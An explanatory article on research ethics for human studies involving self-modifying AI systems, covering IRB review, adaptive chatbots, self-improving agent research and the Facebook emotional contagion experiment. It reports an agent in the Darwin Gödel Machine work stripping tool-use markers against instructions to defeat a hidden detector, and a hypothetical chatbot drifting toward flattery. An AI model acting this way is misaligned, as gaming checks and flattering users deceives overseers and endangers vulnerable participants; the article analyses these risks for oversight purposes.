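# Research Ethics for Studies That Expose People to Self-Modifying AI Systems

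## How research on people is reviewed

Research ethics is the set of principles and rules for how investigators may treat the people they study. An investigator who wants to test something on people, such as a drug, a teaching method or a piece of software, usually needs a committee's approval and then each person's consent. The committee is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee in many other countries. The three main safeguards for participants are informed consent, a review that weighs risks against benefits before the study starts, and oversight while it runs.

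Each safeguard depends on a written description of what will happen to participants. This works well for a pill, which has the same composition in every bottle, but less well for an AI system that rewrites its own instructions, memory or code as it runs. Such a system can stop matching the description within weeks without anyone deciding to change it.

### The Belmont principles

The American rules are a response to abuse. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, researchers watched the disease run its course in poor rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which created a national commission to identify the principles that research on people should follow. The commission set them out in the *Belmont Report* (1979), which American review boards still use as their starting point.

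Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to. It requires informed consent, which the commission thought depends on adequate information, real understanding and freedom from pressure. Beneficence is a duty to avoid harm and to maximize the balance of benefit over harm, which requires assessing risks and benefits. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it. It requires selecting participants fairly, so that investigators do not keep recruiting prisoners or welfare patients because they are easy to reach and manipulate.

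The University of Washington's August 2025 guidance on medical AI research places the duty to monitor safety data under beneficence; oversight during a study has no separate principle. That seems right, since researchers estimate risk before the first participant arrives and need to check that estimate against what happens once the study begins.

### One study, from protocol to approval

The principles have legal force through the Common Rule, the regulation that governs research US federal agencies conduct or fund. The agencies first published it in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017. The Congressional Research Service's overview for Congress, *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), treats that revision as the rule in force. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the text as the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory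 Text* (2018).

Suppose that a university team with a federal grant wants to give 200 stressed adults a wellbeing chatbot for a year. Researchers at Dartmouth have already built a similar chatbot, Therabot, which VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes as the first generative AI mental health chatbot with clinical results in a published trial. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, noted in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorized any chatbot for that purpose.

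The team starts with a protocol, the document that sets out the research question, who can enroll, what will happen to them and how the investigators will handle the data. On its page *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) tells investigators to explain any use of AI there, so that the board can review it. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that federal agencies now use for all AI.)

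The protocol then goes to the IRB. The board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest stay out of the review. The board can call in specialists, who advise but do not vote, and may need them for AI. In *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, Huang (2026), a reviewer at Emory University, gives the personal view that an AI expert should generally take part when participants talk directly to generative AI that has no fixed script, as they do in the chatbot study.

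How closely the board looks depends on which of three tracks the study takes.

| Track | What qualifies | Who examines it | Yearly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Listed categories, such as ordinary classroom practice, many surveys, and brief, harmless behavioral interventions with adults who agree | Nobody on the board, or one reviewer for a limited check | No |
| Expedited | Categories on a list that HHS publishes, if the risk is minimal; also minor changes to approved studies | The chair or one or more experienced members | Only if the board decides on it |
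| Convened board | Everything else | A meeting with a majority of members present, including a non-scientist | At least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains |

The chatbot study cannot claim the exemption for harmless behavioral interventions because a year of conversations is not brief. Whether it qualifies for expedited review depends largely on whether it poses more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal when the likelihood and severity of the harm or discomfort anticipated from the research are no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A questionnaire about sleep would normally meet this standard, while a first trial of a new drug would not. Careful boards might well disagree about the chatbot study. Many people already confide in chatbots, so talking to one is arguably part of daily life, but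 poor advice could do real harm to a participant in a bad state.

Researchers can run a study without consent only if the board finds that it poses minimal risk. The same finding makes a study eligible for expedited review, where yearly review is not required by default, so a board that underestimates the risk at the start loses later chances to notice its mistake.

Whichever track applies, reviewers of a non-exempt study apply the same criteria. Risks must be as low as sound study design allows, and reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. Investigators must select participants fairly. The plan must provide for consent and, where appropriate, for protecting privacy and monitoring the data to keep participants safe. The board should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results, so a member cannot count the effects that AI companions might have on society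 among the study's risks. If the board is satisfied, it approves the research "within the constraints set forth by the IRB", which permits the investigators to do what the protocol describes, under the board's conditions.

### Consent, waiver and later changes

Once the study is approved, the team can enroll people. The team first tells each participant the study's purpose, length, procedures and reasonably foreseeable risks, and explains that they can leave at any time without penalty.

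A board can also let a team proceed without consent, by waiving it, or leave out some of the usual information, by altering it. Under the general waiver provision, the study must pose no more than minimal risk, be impracticable without the waiver, and not harm participants' rights or welfare. If the team wants data that identify individuals, it must show that the study could not practicably be done without identifiable data. Where appropriate, participants must receive an explanation afterwards. The University of Washington notes that AI research on existing data may qualify. The chatbot team would struggle to get a waiver because its participants are using the chatbot and the team could easily ask them for consent.

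Investigators must conduct the study as the board approved it. To change anything, they must submit an amendment and wait for approval, unless waiting would leave a participant exposed to an immediate hazard. At continuing review, the yearly check in the table, the board reviews the study again and can set a shorter interval for riskier work. It can also suspend or end a study that departs from its terms or involves unexpected serious harm.

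### Several boards, several countries

Large studies multiply these steps. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial that nine bodies approved. The University of Michigan's board acted for its own university and ten others, while the remaining eight institutions, among them the University of Hong Kong and the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad, gave their own approval. The Common Rule generally requires a single board for the American part of a multi-site study, but this trial had no federal money. Nine approvals are a nuisance even for a fixed system, and if the system changed every month, each body might expect to see every amendment.

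Europe has no single counterpart to the Common Rule. EU law regulates trials of medicines and clinical investigations of medical devices, and EU data protection law applies to the personal data in both. For much behavioral research, the requirement for ethics review comes from national law, funders or the university. When an American agency supports research abroad, it can accept local procedures if they protect people at least as well as the Common Rule does.

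The timing of review is also a concern in Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wrote in *Looking before we leap* (2022) that research ethics committees traditionally evaluate a project only once, before it begins. It argued that many harms from AI research become visible only later, and urged committees to review high-risk projects at several stages. Its evidence came from a literature review, workshops with 42 people from AI and data science institutions, and eight interviews. This evidence is informed opinion and does not include a count of the harms that committees missed.

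US rules also leave some studies uncovered. A company that pays for its own study doesn't have to follow the Common Rule unless another law or agreement requires it. The FDA has separate rules for studies of medical products, but NIH explains that software that promotes relaxation or stress reduction without referring to a disease is not a medical device. Under these two sets of federal rules, a company could therefore run the same wellbeing study with its own money without needing a board to review it.

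### Locked, adaptive and self-modifying systems

Much of the vocabulary for software that changes comes from medicine. In a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process, which the FDA split into two stages. The algorithm first learns from new data how to behave differently. An update then puts the new version into use, after which the same input can produce a different output.

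The FDA's test for "locked" is too strict for chatbots. Most of them choose their words partly at random, so a system that has not changed can give two different answers to the same question. For the ethics of a study, it is more useful to call a system locked if its instructions, stored memory, code and weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training) stay the same throughout the study, even if its replies vary. An adaptive system changes its behavior during use because it learns from new data.

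A self-modifying system is an adaptive system that alters its own instructions, memory, code or weights without a person approving each change. Computer scientists more often write "self-evolving", and their definitions differ at the edges. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, set three conditions. Some signal of success must steer the changes, the changes must last beyond a single session, and the system must decide for itself when to change and what. Designers may fix outer limits, but nobody signs off the individual steps. In their notation,

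θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

where θₜ is the state of the system at step t, τₜ is the record of its interactions during that step, rₜ is the feedback it received, and f is the procedure that turns these into the next state. In some systems parts of f belong to θ, which means that the system can also rewrite the procedure by which it changes.

Lin and colleagues exclude a system that merely stores every conversation, because nothing steers it toward a goal. That exclusion is too strict for research ethics, because a chatbot with a growing memory may treat a participant differently over time whether or not it is optimizing anything. The terms also vary in whether they cover changes to a model's weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) counts changes to a system's parameters, context, tools or architecture as self-evolution, while *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) uses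 "self-modification" for agents that rewrite their prompts or code and leave the weights alone. A system can therefore still modify itself under a protocol that freezes its weights.

### From January to March

In January the board approves a study in which the wellbeing chatbot teaches breathing exercises, talks people through a bad day and refers anyone who sounds desperate to a counselor. The protocol mentions that the chatbot learns from participants' ratings. Every night it uses those ratings to rewrite its own instructions. Suppose people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. By March the chatbot sides with participants more, challenges them less and brings up the counselor later in the conversation. A shift in this direction is plausible, since GAO describes chatbots as already prone to flattery and lists system prompts and reward signals among the settings that companies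 must adjust to reduce it.

The Common Rule has no provision that settles whether a study needs new approval when its chatbot rewrites its own instructions each night. The amendment procedure starts when somebody proposes a change, and nobody proposed this one. No investigator has broken a rule on purpose. One could say that the study is still the approved one, since the board agreed to a chatbot that learns from ratings and participants still have one, but the approval would then cover almost anything the chatbot turns into. One could also say that each rewrite changes the research and needs approval in advance, in which case the study would stop every morning until a reviewer had read the new instructions.

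Meanwhile, the system keeps changing. A version is the state of the system between one change and the next, and there may be about sixty versions between January and March. The review lag is the time between a change and the completion of a reviewer's examination of it. Here it could be very long, because a yearly review would fall due as the study ended, and the expedited track might not require one.

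Research has always involved variation. Human therapists in a trial also improvise and learn, and boards approve such trials based on the therapists' training and a treatment manual. The comparison with a self-modifying AI system is fair up to a point, but a therapist's new habit reaches only that therapist's patients, and usually slowly, while a rewritten instruction can reach all 200 participants overnight.

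Review bodies have begun to address AI systems that change. The *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), by the MRCT Center, a clinical research policy group, and the review company WCG, lists adaptive learning among the new challenges for boards. Huang wants applicants to distinguish between fixed use, changes to prompts or tools, weight updates and continuous learning, because risk is harder to evaluate consistently when a model changes. The University of Washington wants the consent form to state whether the AI is static or adaptive. It also reviews AI development in stages (discovery, translation, deployment) and requires a new submission for each. But these stages follow the developer's progress, so a chatbot in deployment can modify itself every night without entering a new stage.

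## How an AI system can change during a study

The wellbeing chatbot rewrites its own instructions every night, but a system can also drift from an approved protocol in other ways. An algorithm can change the odds that a participant gets a particular message. A team can retrain the model on what participants have told it. An agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as running code) can edit its own code or weights, and the company that supplies the model can replace the model. The table lists these changes roughly in order of how hard they are to review. A change is easier to review if it leaves a record that a person can read, and if reading that record is enough to predict what the system will do.

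| Route | What triggers a change | What changes | How often | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm that chooses messages | A participant's response | The odds of each message | After each response or each night | Odds and outcomes, which anyone can recompute |
| Memory and instruction files | A conversation, or a scheduled look back at several | Text that the model reads before replying | Every session or every night | Readable text, if the team saves old versions |
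| Retraining on conversations | A date or a quantity of new data | The model's weights | As the team schedules it | Training data and saved weights |
| Agent that rewrites itself | The system's own test results | Code, tools or weights | Minutes to hours | Code edits or saved weights, if the agent cannot tamper with them |
| Supplier's update | A company's decision | Anything on the company's servers | Unpredictable | Possibly none that the team can see |

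### An algorithm that learns which message to send

The simplest adaptive system chooses among messages that people have already written. Suppose investigators have written two reminders to do a breathing exercise, A and B, and the board has approved both. A conventional randomized trial would give participants an equal chance of getting either one throughout. A team that wants more participants to get the better reminder can use Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that shifts the odds toward whichever seems to work better as results come in.

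The algorithm keeps a probability distribution for each reminder's success rate. Each distribution starts as Beta(1, 1), which makes every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each success adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. To choose a reminder, the algorithm draws a random value from each distribution and sends the reminder with the higher value. Participant 1 therefore has a 0.5 probability of getting A.

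Suppose that after 40 participants each reminder has gone out 20 times, and that A has succeeded 12 times and B 8 times. The distributions are now:

A: Beta(1 + 12, 1 + 8) = Beta(13, 9), with a mean of 0.59

B: Beta(1 + 8, 1 + 12) = Beta(9, 13), with a mean of 0.41

The distributions for A and B overlap, but a draw from A's is higher than a draw from B's about 89% of the time, so participant 41 has about an 89% chance of getting A. If participant 41 gets A and does the exercise, participant 42's chance of getting A rises to 91%, but if participant 41 ignores the exercise, it falls to 86%.

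The evidence behind this shift is weak. If both reminders really worked half the time, chance alone would produce a gap of four or more successes in about 27% of studies that tried each reminder 20 times. The algorithm still tries B now and then, so it can correct itself, but that doesn't help the people who got the worse reminder in the meantime.

Even so, this route is fairly easy to review. The board has read both reminders, so nobody can receive unapproved text. Some trials also limit how far the odds may move. If the team stores every response, an outsider can recompute participant 41's odds exactly. Review takes more work when the algorithm also uses mood or time of day, because it then keeps different odds for each situation.

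### Memory and instruction files

A language model reads text before it replies, so a system can change a great deal by changing that text, even if the model stays the same. In *Beyond the Capability Boundary*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that reuse feedback and stored experience from agents that use experience to update their weights. An agent of the first kind might save lessons from past tasks and consult them when a similar task comes up.

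In the chatbot study, the stored text could be a memory about one participant ("prefers short replies") or an instruction file that applies to everyone. A memory might change after every conversation and the instruction file every night. Anyone on the team can read both, but it's hard to predict how they will affect the chatbot's replies. A reviewer would probably approve an instruction to respect a participant's wish not to be pressed. But if the model already tends to agree with people, the same instruction could lead it to mention the counselor only after the participant has stopped reading. The team can only find out by running the old and new instructions on the same test conversations, several times each because replies vary.

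The team can also lose the record by accident. If the system overwrites a file each night, only the latest wording survives. To establish which version a participant used on February 12, the team needs to have saved every version from the start, along with the time each took effect. Memories also contain private remarks, so the protocol has to specify who may read them, and a reviewer without access can't check them.

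### Retraining on participants' conversations

Retraining changes the model's weights. The team collects conversations, usually with ratings or corrections, and trains the model to make the preferred replies more likely. This may happen monthly or only once in a study, so an ethics board has time to ask for tests of each new version before participants use it.

Nobody can review a change to a model's weights by reading it, because comparing the old and new weights yields an enormous list of altered numbers that can't be reliably translated into a statement such as "mentions the counselor less often". The team can keep the training conversations and a copy of each set of weights, so that it can restore and test an earlier version. A participant's withdrawal is harder to handle. Huang tells study teams to distinguish deleting a person's data from changing a model that has already learned from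 it, and not to promise retraining unless it is feasible.

Retraining can also damage abilities the model already had. In catastrophic forgetting, a model overwrites what it learned earlier while learning from new data, and its performance can suddenly drop. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, include it among the risks of medical AI that keeps learning after hospitals start to use it. Forgetting happens because the same weights serve many purposes, so adjusting them for this month's conversations can weaken a skill that is rarely needed in those conversations.

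Retraining could make the chatbot worse at responding to people in crisis even as its average rating rises. If three conversations in a thousand involve someone desperate, improvements in the other 997 could outweigh worse responses in those three.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a programming agent that improves its own code. Each round starts from an earlier version of the agent. A separate model reads the logs of a task that this version failed and proposes an improvement, which the agent then writes into its own code. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible starting points for later rounds. Otherwise the procedure discards it. No person approves the edits, and the underlying language model does not change.

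One run of 80 rounds took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new version, and cost about $22,000. The best version solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, while the original agent solved 20.0%. In a run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had given itself more precise editing tools and had learned to make several attempts and choose the best.

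Self-improvement explains only part of the gain on SWE-bench. When the original agent made all the changes, so that the agent making the edits never improved, the score still reached 39.0%, a gain of 19 points rather than 30. Without the archive, the score reached only 23.0%.

Only 51.3% of the versions in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. That does little harm in an experiment with no participants, because a broken programming agent fails its tests at once and the procedure discards it. But a chatbot that had become worse at recognizing despair might pass every test its designers thought to include.

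The archive gives reviewers a line-by-line history of the code, which is much easier to examine than a change in weights. However, a system that can edit its own code may also be able to edit what it records. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment to stop the agent from pretending to have used tools. Their software added a marker to each genuine use of a tool, and a hidden detector searched for that marker in the model's ordinary text, where it would appear only if the model was imitating a tool. After two modifications, one version achieved a perfect score because it had removed the markers, against instructions, which left the detector nothing to find. The researchers had hidden the detector because this sort of evasion was more common when the agent could see it.

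In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to improve, and the agent cannot change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent rewrite that step too. They ran each method five times, for 80 rounds on programming and 100 on other tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, median scores rose from 0.084 to 0.267 on the Polyglot programming benchmark and from 0.060 to 0.372 on designing rewards for a simulated robot. The score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.710, although the original agent scored 0 partly because it did not answer in the required format. The language models and the tests stayed fixed, and the researchers do not consider the results evidence of unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

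Some agents built themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance, neither of which the initial agent had. This result matters more to a review board because the board could approve a system without memory and find some weeks later that the system had acquired one.

Both experiments at least test each new version before building on it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. If a system with this design talked to participants, it could change halfway through a conversation, leaving no time for anyone to examine the new version before someone uses it.

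### Models that write their own training data

An agent can also change its weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage and lists what follows from it. Training on this list, called a self-edit, makes a small update to the weights. The researchers then ask the model questions about the passage without showing it the text. An outer training loop rewards the self-edits that lead to the best answers, so the model gradually learns to write better self-edits.

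Before any update, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised the score only to 33.5%, while training on SEAL's self-edits raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% reached with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. On a set of visual puzzles, 72.5% of SEAL's self-edits led to a correct answer, against 20% for a model that had not been trained to write them. That test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers chose because they knew a model of that size could solve them with the right training.

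Applying and testing a self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would fall about 15 self-edits further behind with every review.

A self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL and its own method are more limited, since the model produces only training data and training settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. This limit helps reviewers because they can at least read the data. Other methods give them less to read. For example, Liu and colleagues randomly nudge a small set of added weights, check whether the known correct answer has become more likely, and move the weights in the directions that helped, without producing any description of the change in words.

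Zweiger and colleagues also tested for forgetting. They gave the model a stream of passages, updated it after each one and questioned it again about all the earlier passages. Performance on the earlier passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated but did not collapse. SEAL has no mechanism to protect old knowledge, so a system designed to retain it might do better. In a study, a gradual decline is arguably worse than a sudden collapse, because no single update looks bad enough to justify stopping.

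### Whether the changes are improvements

A rising score is weak evidence that a self-modifying system is getting better for participants. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 114 studies of systems that improve themselves, 90 of which described their own system as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60% tested the result on tasks that were not used to choose the changes, and 22% repeated the whole process at least twice and checked each outcome. In a random sample that people coded by hand, the shares were 45% and 14%.

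They also worked out what happens when none of the changes helps. Suppose that a system tries N changes, that each leaves its true quality the same, and that its scores contain independent random errors. If it keeps every change that beats the best score so far, the expected number of changes it keeps is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

Over 60 nightly rewrites, the chatbot would adopt about 3.7 new sets of instructions on average, and its score would rise, but participants would gain nothing.

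Testing the system on new conversations can correct a false impression of improvement only if the grader doesn't share the bias that steered the changes. If participants reward agreement and the AI model grading the tests also gives agreeable replies higher scores, the system will appear to have improved when it hasn't. If the system alters its own grader, scores from before and after the alteration no longer measure the same thing.

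### When the supplier changes the model

Many research teams use a language model that runs on a company's servers. The company can replace the model, adjust its safety filters or change its hidden instructions for reasons unrelated to the study. Someone at the company approves these changes, so the system is not strictly self-modifying, but the result is much the same for participants and the board. The difference is that the team may not know about a change, so it may wrongly, though in good faith, describe the system as locked in its protocol.

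Suppliers often let customers request a dated version of a model. Zweiger's team, for example, recorded the model that graded its answers as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Huang wants applications to name the provider and version. A dated name helps considerably, but it may not cover the filters and other software around the model, and a supplier can retire the version before a year-long study ends.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the SWE-bench run and changed only its language model. On 200 tasks, the agent solved 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini and 59.5% with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original agent solved more with o3-mini (23.0%) than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (19.0%). A team therefore can't assume that a model with better general scores will improve its study. It has to test the new model together with the study's instructions.

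### Copies that drift apart

The changes described so far happen over time, which Hatherley and Sparrow call diachronic evolution. They argue that the debate about adaptive medical AI has neglected synchronic variation, the differences between copies in use at the same time. Suppose two hospitals install the same system in January. Each copy learns from its own hospital's patients, records and habits, and small differences in this data can have large effects on what it learns. Eventually the same patient's data may produce different outputs at the two hospitals.

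The chatbot study could have this problem at a single site. With one shared instruction file, the chatbot has about 60 versions by March. If it also keeps a memory for each of the 200 participants and updates it daily, the system could have 200 × 60 = 12,000 different states, and possibly no two participants would ever talk to the same one. A reviewer who tests one copy learns only a limited amount about the others.

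Federated learning can keep copies of an AI system the same across sites. Each site trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into one version for everyone. Sites need suitable computers and data in a common format. Huang warns that the shared updates may still reveal information about participants. A common version can also serve some groups of patients less well than a local one would.

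Shared learning also lets one person's input affect everyone else. Hatherley and Sparrow note that an attack on a locked system can spoil only individual outputs, whereas an attack on an adaptive system can affect all its future uses. In the chatbot study, a participant who deliberately gave high ratings to harmful replies could influence the replies the other 199 received.

Hatherley and Sparrow concede that clinicians already cope with equipment and practices that differ between hospitals and change over the years, but they argue that adaptive systems may change faster than clinicians can adjust. They add that if copies of a system diverge, someone has to monitor each one, and that the cost could discourage companies from developing such systems at all. They conclude that where federated learning is impractical, users must either accept the variation or do without adaptive systems.

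## When learning from users counts as research

Ethics boards review only research, so a university needs a board's approval to study the wellbeing chatbot with 200 adults. Without that approval, a company could sell the same chatbot to a million customers and let it rewrite its instructions every night based on their ratings, even though each customer would face the same risks as a study participant.

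### The legal definition

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (Department of Health and Human Services, *Definitions for purposes of this policy*, 2020). The regulation does not define "generalizable", but review boards usually take it to mean knowledge that applies beyond the people and place studied. Whether an activity counts as research therefore depends on its purpose. A hospital that counts infections on its own wards to reduce them is not doing research, but the same count probably is research if the hospital sets out to show other hospitals which method works. Publication is a useful clue to the purpose, but it isn't part of the definition.

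The rule also requires that the research involve human subjects. These are living people about whom an investigator gathers information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. An intervention can be a blood test or a change to a person's surroundings for research purposes, which would include rearranging what they see on a screen.

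The department lists some activities that are not research, including journalism, public health surveillance, criminal investigations and certain national security work. Product testing is not on the list. When a company compares two versions of its app, the comparison therefore falls outside the definition only if the company isn't trying to produce generalizable knowledge, which outsiders often find hard to judge.

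The chatbot company is a difficult case. Its nightly rewriting is systematic and in effect tests which instructions earn better ratings. It might reveal that people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, which is a general fact about people. But nobody wrote the procedure to establish that fact, and the finding may appear only in the chatbot's own instructions. The company's lawyers would probably argue, with good reason, that this is product improvement rather than research.

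Even if the nightly learning were research, the Common Rule would not apply to a company that funds its own work. Whether the work must be reviewed therefore depends on its purpose and on who funds or conducts it, which have little to do with how risky it is.

### The Facebook experiment

The best-known dispute over this gap began with a change to Facebook's News Feed, the page where users see what their friends have posted. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) asked whether emotions spread through what people read online. Kramer worked at Facebook, Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Guillory was a Cornell doctoral student at the time of the experiment. The experiment ran from January 11 to 18, 2012, on 689,003 people.

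Facebook's News Feed already left out much of what friends posted, because there was more than anyone could read, and the company constantly tested changes to the algorithm that chose the posts. For this experiment, software labeled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. No researcher read the posts. One group then saw fewer positive posts, and another saw fewer negative ones. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out of the feed on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages, and the experiment did not affect direct messages.

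Each experimental group needed its own control group because positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones. About 46.8% of posts contained a positive word, so a user who lost 10% of positive posts lost 4.68% of all posts. A matching control user lost 4.68% of posts at random. Negative words appeared in 22.4% of posts, so users who lost 10% of negative posts, and their matching controls, lost 2.24% of all posts.

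The researchers then counted emotional words in what the users themselves wrote.

| Change to the News Feed | Positive words (share of all words) | Negative words (share of all words) | Total words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | Down 0.1 percentage points | Up 0.04 points | Down 3.3% |
| Fewer negative posts | Up 0.06 points | Down 0.07 points | Down 0.3% |

The shifts in emotional words were tiny. People who posted during the week wrote about 200 words each, so the largest shift amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people. The effects ranged from 0.02 down to 0.001 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects add up, and that at Facebook's size in early 2013 even the smallest would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

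The average change doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. A shift of this size could come from a trivial change in everyone or a serious change in a few people, and word counts measure what people wrote, which may differ from how they felt. About 155,000 people who posted that week were in the group that saw fewer positive posts. The researchers reported only that participants had to view Facebook in English. They did not report excluding teenagers or people with depression, and a review board would probably have asked about both groups.

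### Why Cornell did not review it

Facebook ran the experiment as a private company, so the Common Rule did not apply to it. But two of the three authors were at Cornell, and the journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), required approval from the authors' review board and a statement that participants had consented.

The authors wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy, as every user does before opening an account. Accounts of the study's approval differ, and the law professor James Grimmelmann collected them in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014). Susan Fiske, who edited the article for the journal, told reporters that the authors had claimed approval from Cornell's board, which had treated the study as using an existing dataset. Fiske had been concerned about the ethics herself but decided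 that the journal should not second-guess the board.

Cornell said its board had concluded that no review was necessary. It said Hancock and Guillory took part in initial discussions, analyzed results and helped write the article, but did not collect data or have access to users' data, and that Hancock was therefore not "directly engaged in human research".

The article credits all three authors with designing the research. If the Cornell authors helped decide what Facebook would do to its users, it seems odd to treat the results as data they merely found. But under federal guidance, whether an institution is "engaged" in a study depends mainly on who intervenes with participants or obtains identifiable information, so someone can help design an experiment and stay outside the rule. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, agreed that federal policy did not require Cornell to review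 the study, according to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*.

PNAS did not withdraw the article, but a month later it published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. In it, editor-in-chief Verma (2014) accepted that Facebook was not obliged to follow the Common Rule and that the rule did not bar the authors from using the data. Verma was still concerned that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

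The law would treat the wellbeing chatbot just as unevenly. The software is the same in every row of this table.

| Who runs the chatbot, and why | Is it research? | Does the Common Rule require review? |
|---|---|---|
| A university with a federal grant, to publish findings | Yes | Yes |
| A company with its own money, to publish findings | Yes | No |
| A company with its own money, to improve its product | Probably not | No |
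| A company, while university staff analyze and publish the results | Yes | Only if the rule binds the university's part and its staff count as engaged |
| A hospital, to improve care for its own patients | Often not | Often not |

### Critics and defenders

Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, part of an online textbook on social research, says critics of the Facebook study had two main complaints. They objected to the lack of any consent beyond the standard terms of service and the lack of meaningful outside review. Grimmelmann, who became the leading legal critic, used the term "IRB laundering" in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015) for what happens when a university that must follow the rules hands enough of the work to a company that doesn't have to. If this became common, the existing protections could gradually break down.

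Grimmelmann and a colleague also complained to the federal research ethics office about Cornell, and to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading privacy policies. They argued that Facebook's user agreement had never warned people that they might become test subjects. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* quotes these complaints along with an appeal to Maryland's attorney general. Maryland law requires anyone who does research on people there to follow the federal rules, whoever funds it. Such a law could cover a company that publishes its findings, but a company that only improves its product could still argue that it isn't doing research.

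Meyer and five other ethicists defended the experiment in a short article in *Nature*, which 28 more signed. Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* describes the worry that harsh criticism would drive this kind of research underground. That worry is reasonable, because a company that keeps its findings to itself avoids public anger and has a better claim to fall outside the legal definition of research.

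Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, made the defense more general. Businesses, doctors and lawmakers constantly introduce new products and policies, and for most of these no regulator requires evidence of safety first. An A/B test gives different versions to randomly chosen users and compares the results. Meyer thinks people are mistaken to find this more suspicious than giving everyone one untested version, an error called the "A/B illusion". On this view, responsible companies should test continually, and sometimes have a moral duty to.

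Suppose the chatbot company writes new instructions that seriously harm one user in 1,000. If it gives the instructions to all one million customers at once, it harms 1,000 people and has no comparison group that might reveal the problem. If it tests them on 10,000 customers first, it harms ten.

This advantage depends on what the company measures. If it records only ratings, it will miss ten people in crisis, and the new instructions may score better in the test and be given to everyone. Facebook's researchers counted words, which would have been a poor way to detect distress, and an outside board could have asked for a better measure. The board could also plausibly have let the experiment proceed without consent, on the view that the risk was minimal and that asking 689,003 people was impracticable, while requiring Facebook to tell them afterwards.

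Meyer's argument works best when both versions are acceptable in themselves and the company would otherwise impose one of them. Facebook fits this fairly well, since it was changing its News Feed anyway, but a system that modifies itself does not. When the wellbeing chatbot rewrites its instructions overnight, nobody has judged the new version acceptable, because nobody has read it. The company could also keep using the previous version until someone has read the new one.

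### Whether people object to experiments as such

Meyer, Heck and colleagues later tested the A/B illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, a mix of US residents recruited online and healthcare professionals (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, 2019). Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The decision was to adopt policy A, to adopt policy B, or to assign people to A or B at random and compare the results.

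In the first study, participants considered a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist to prevent catheter infections. On average, they rated printing the checklist on doctors' badges 3.93 and hanging it on a poster 4.35, but rated an experiment comparing the two only 2.74. The researchers found a similar pattern in six of seven further settings, such as retirement plans and genetic testing, but not for basic income. People with more education or scientific knowledge objected just as much.

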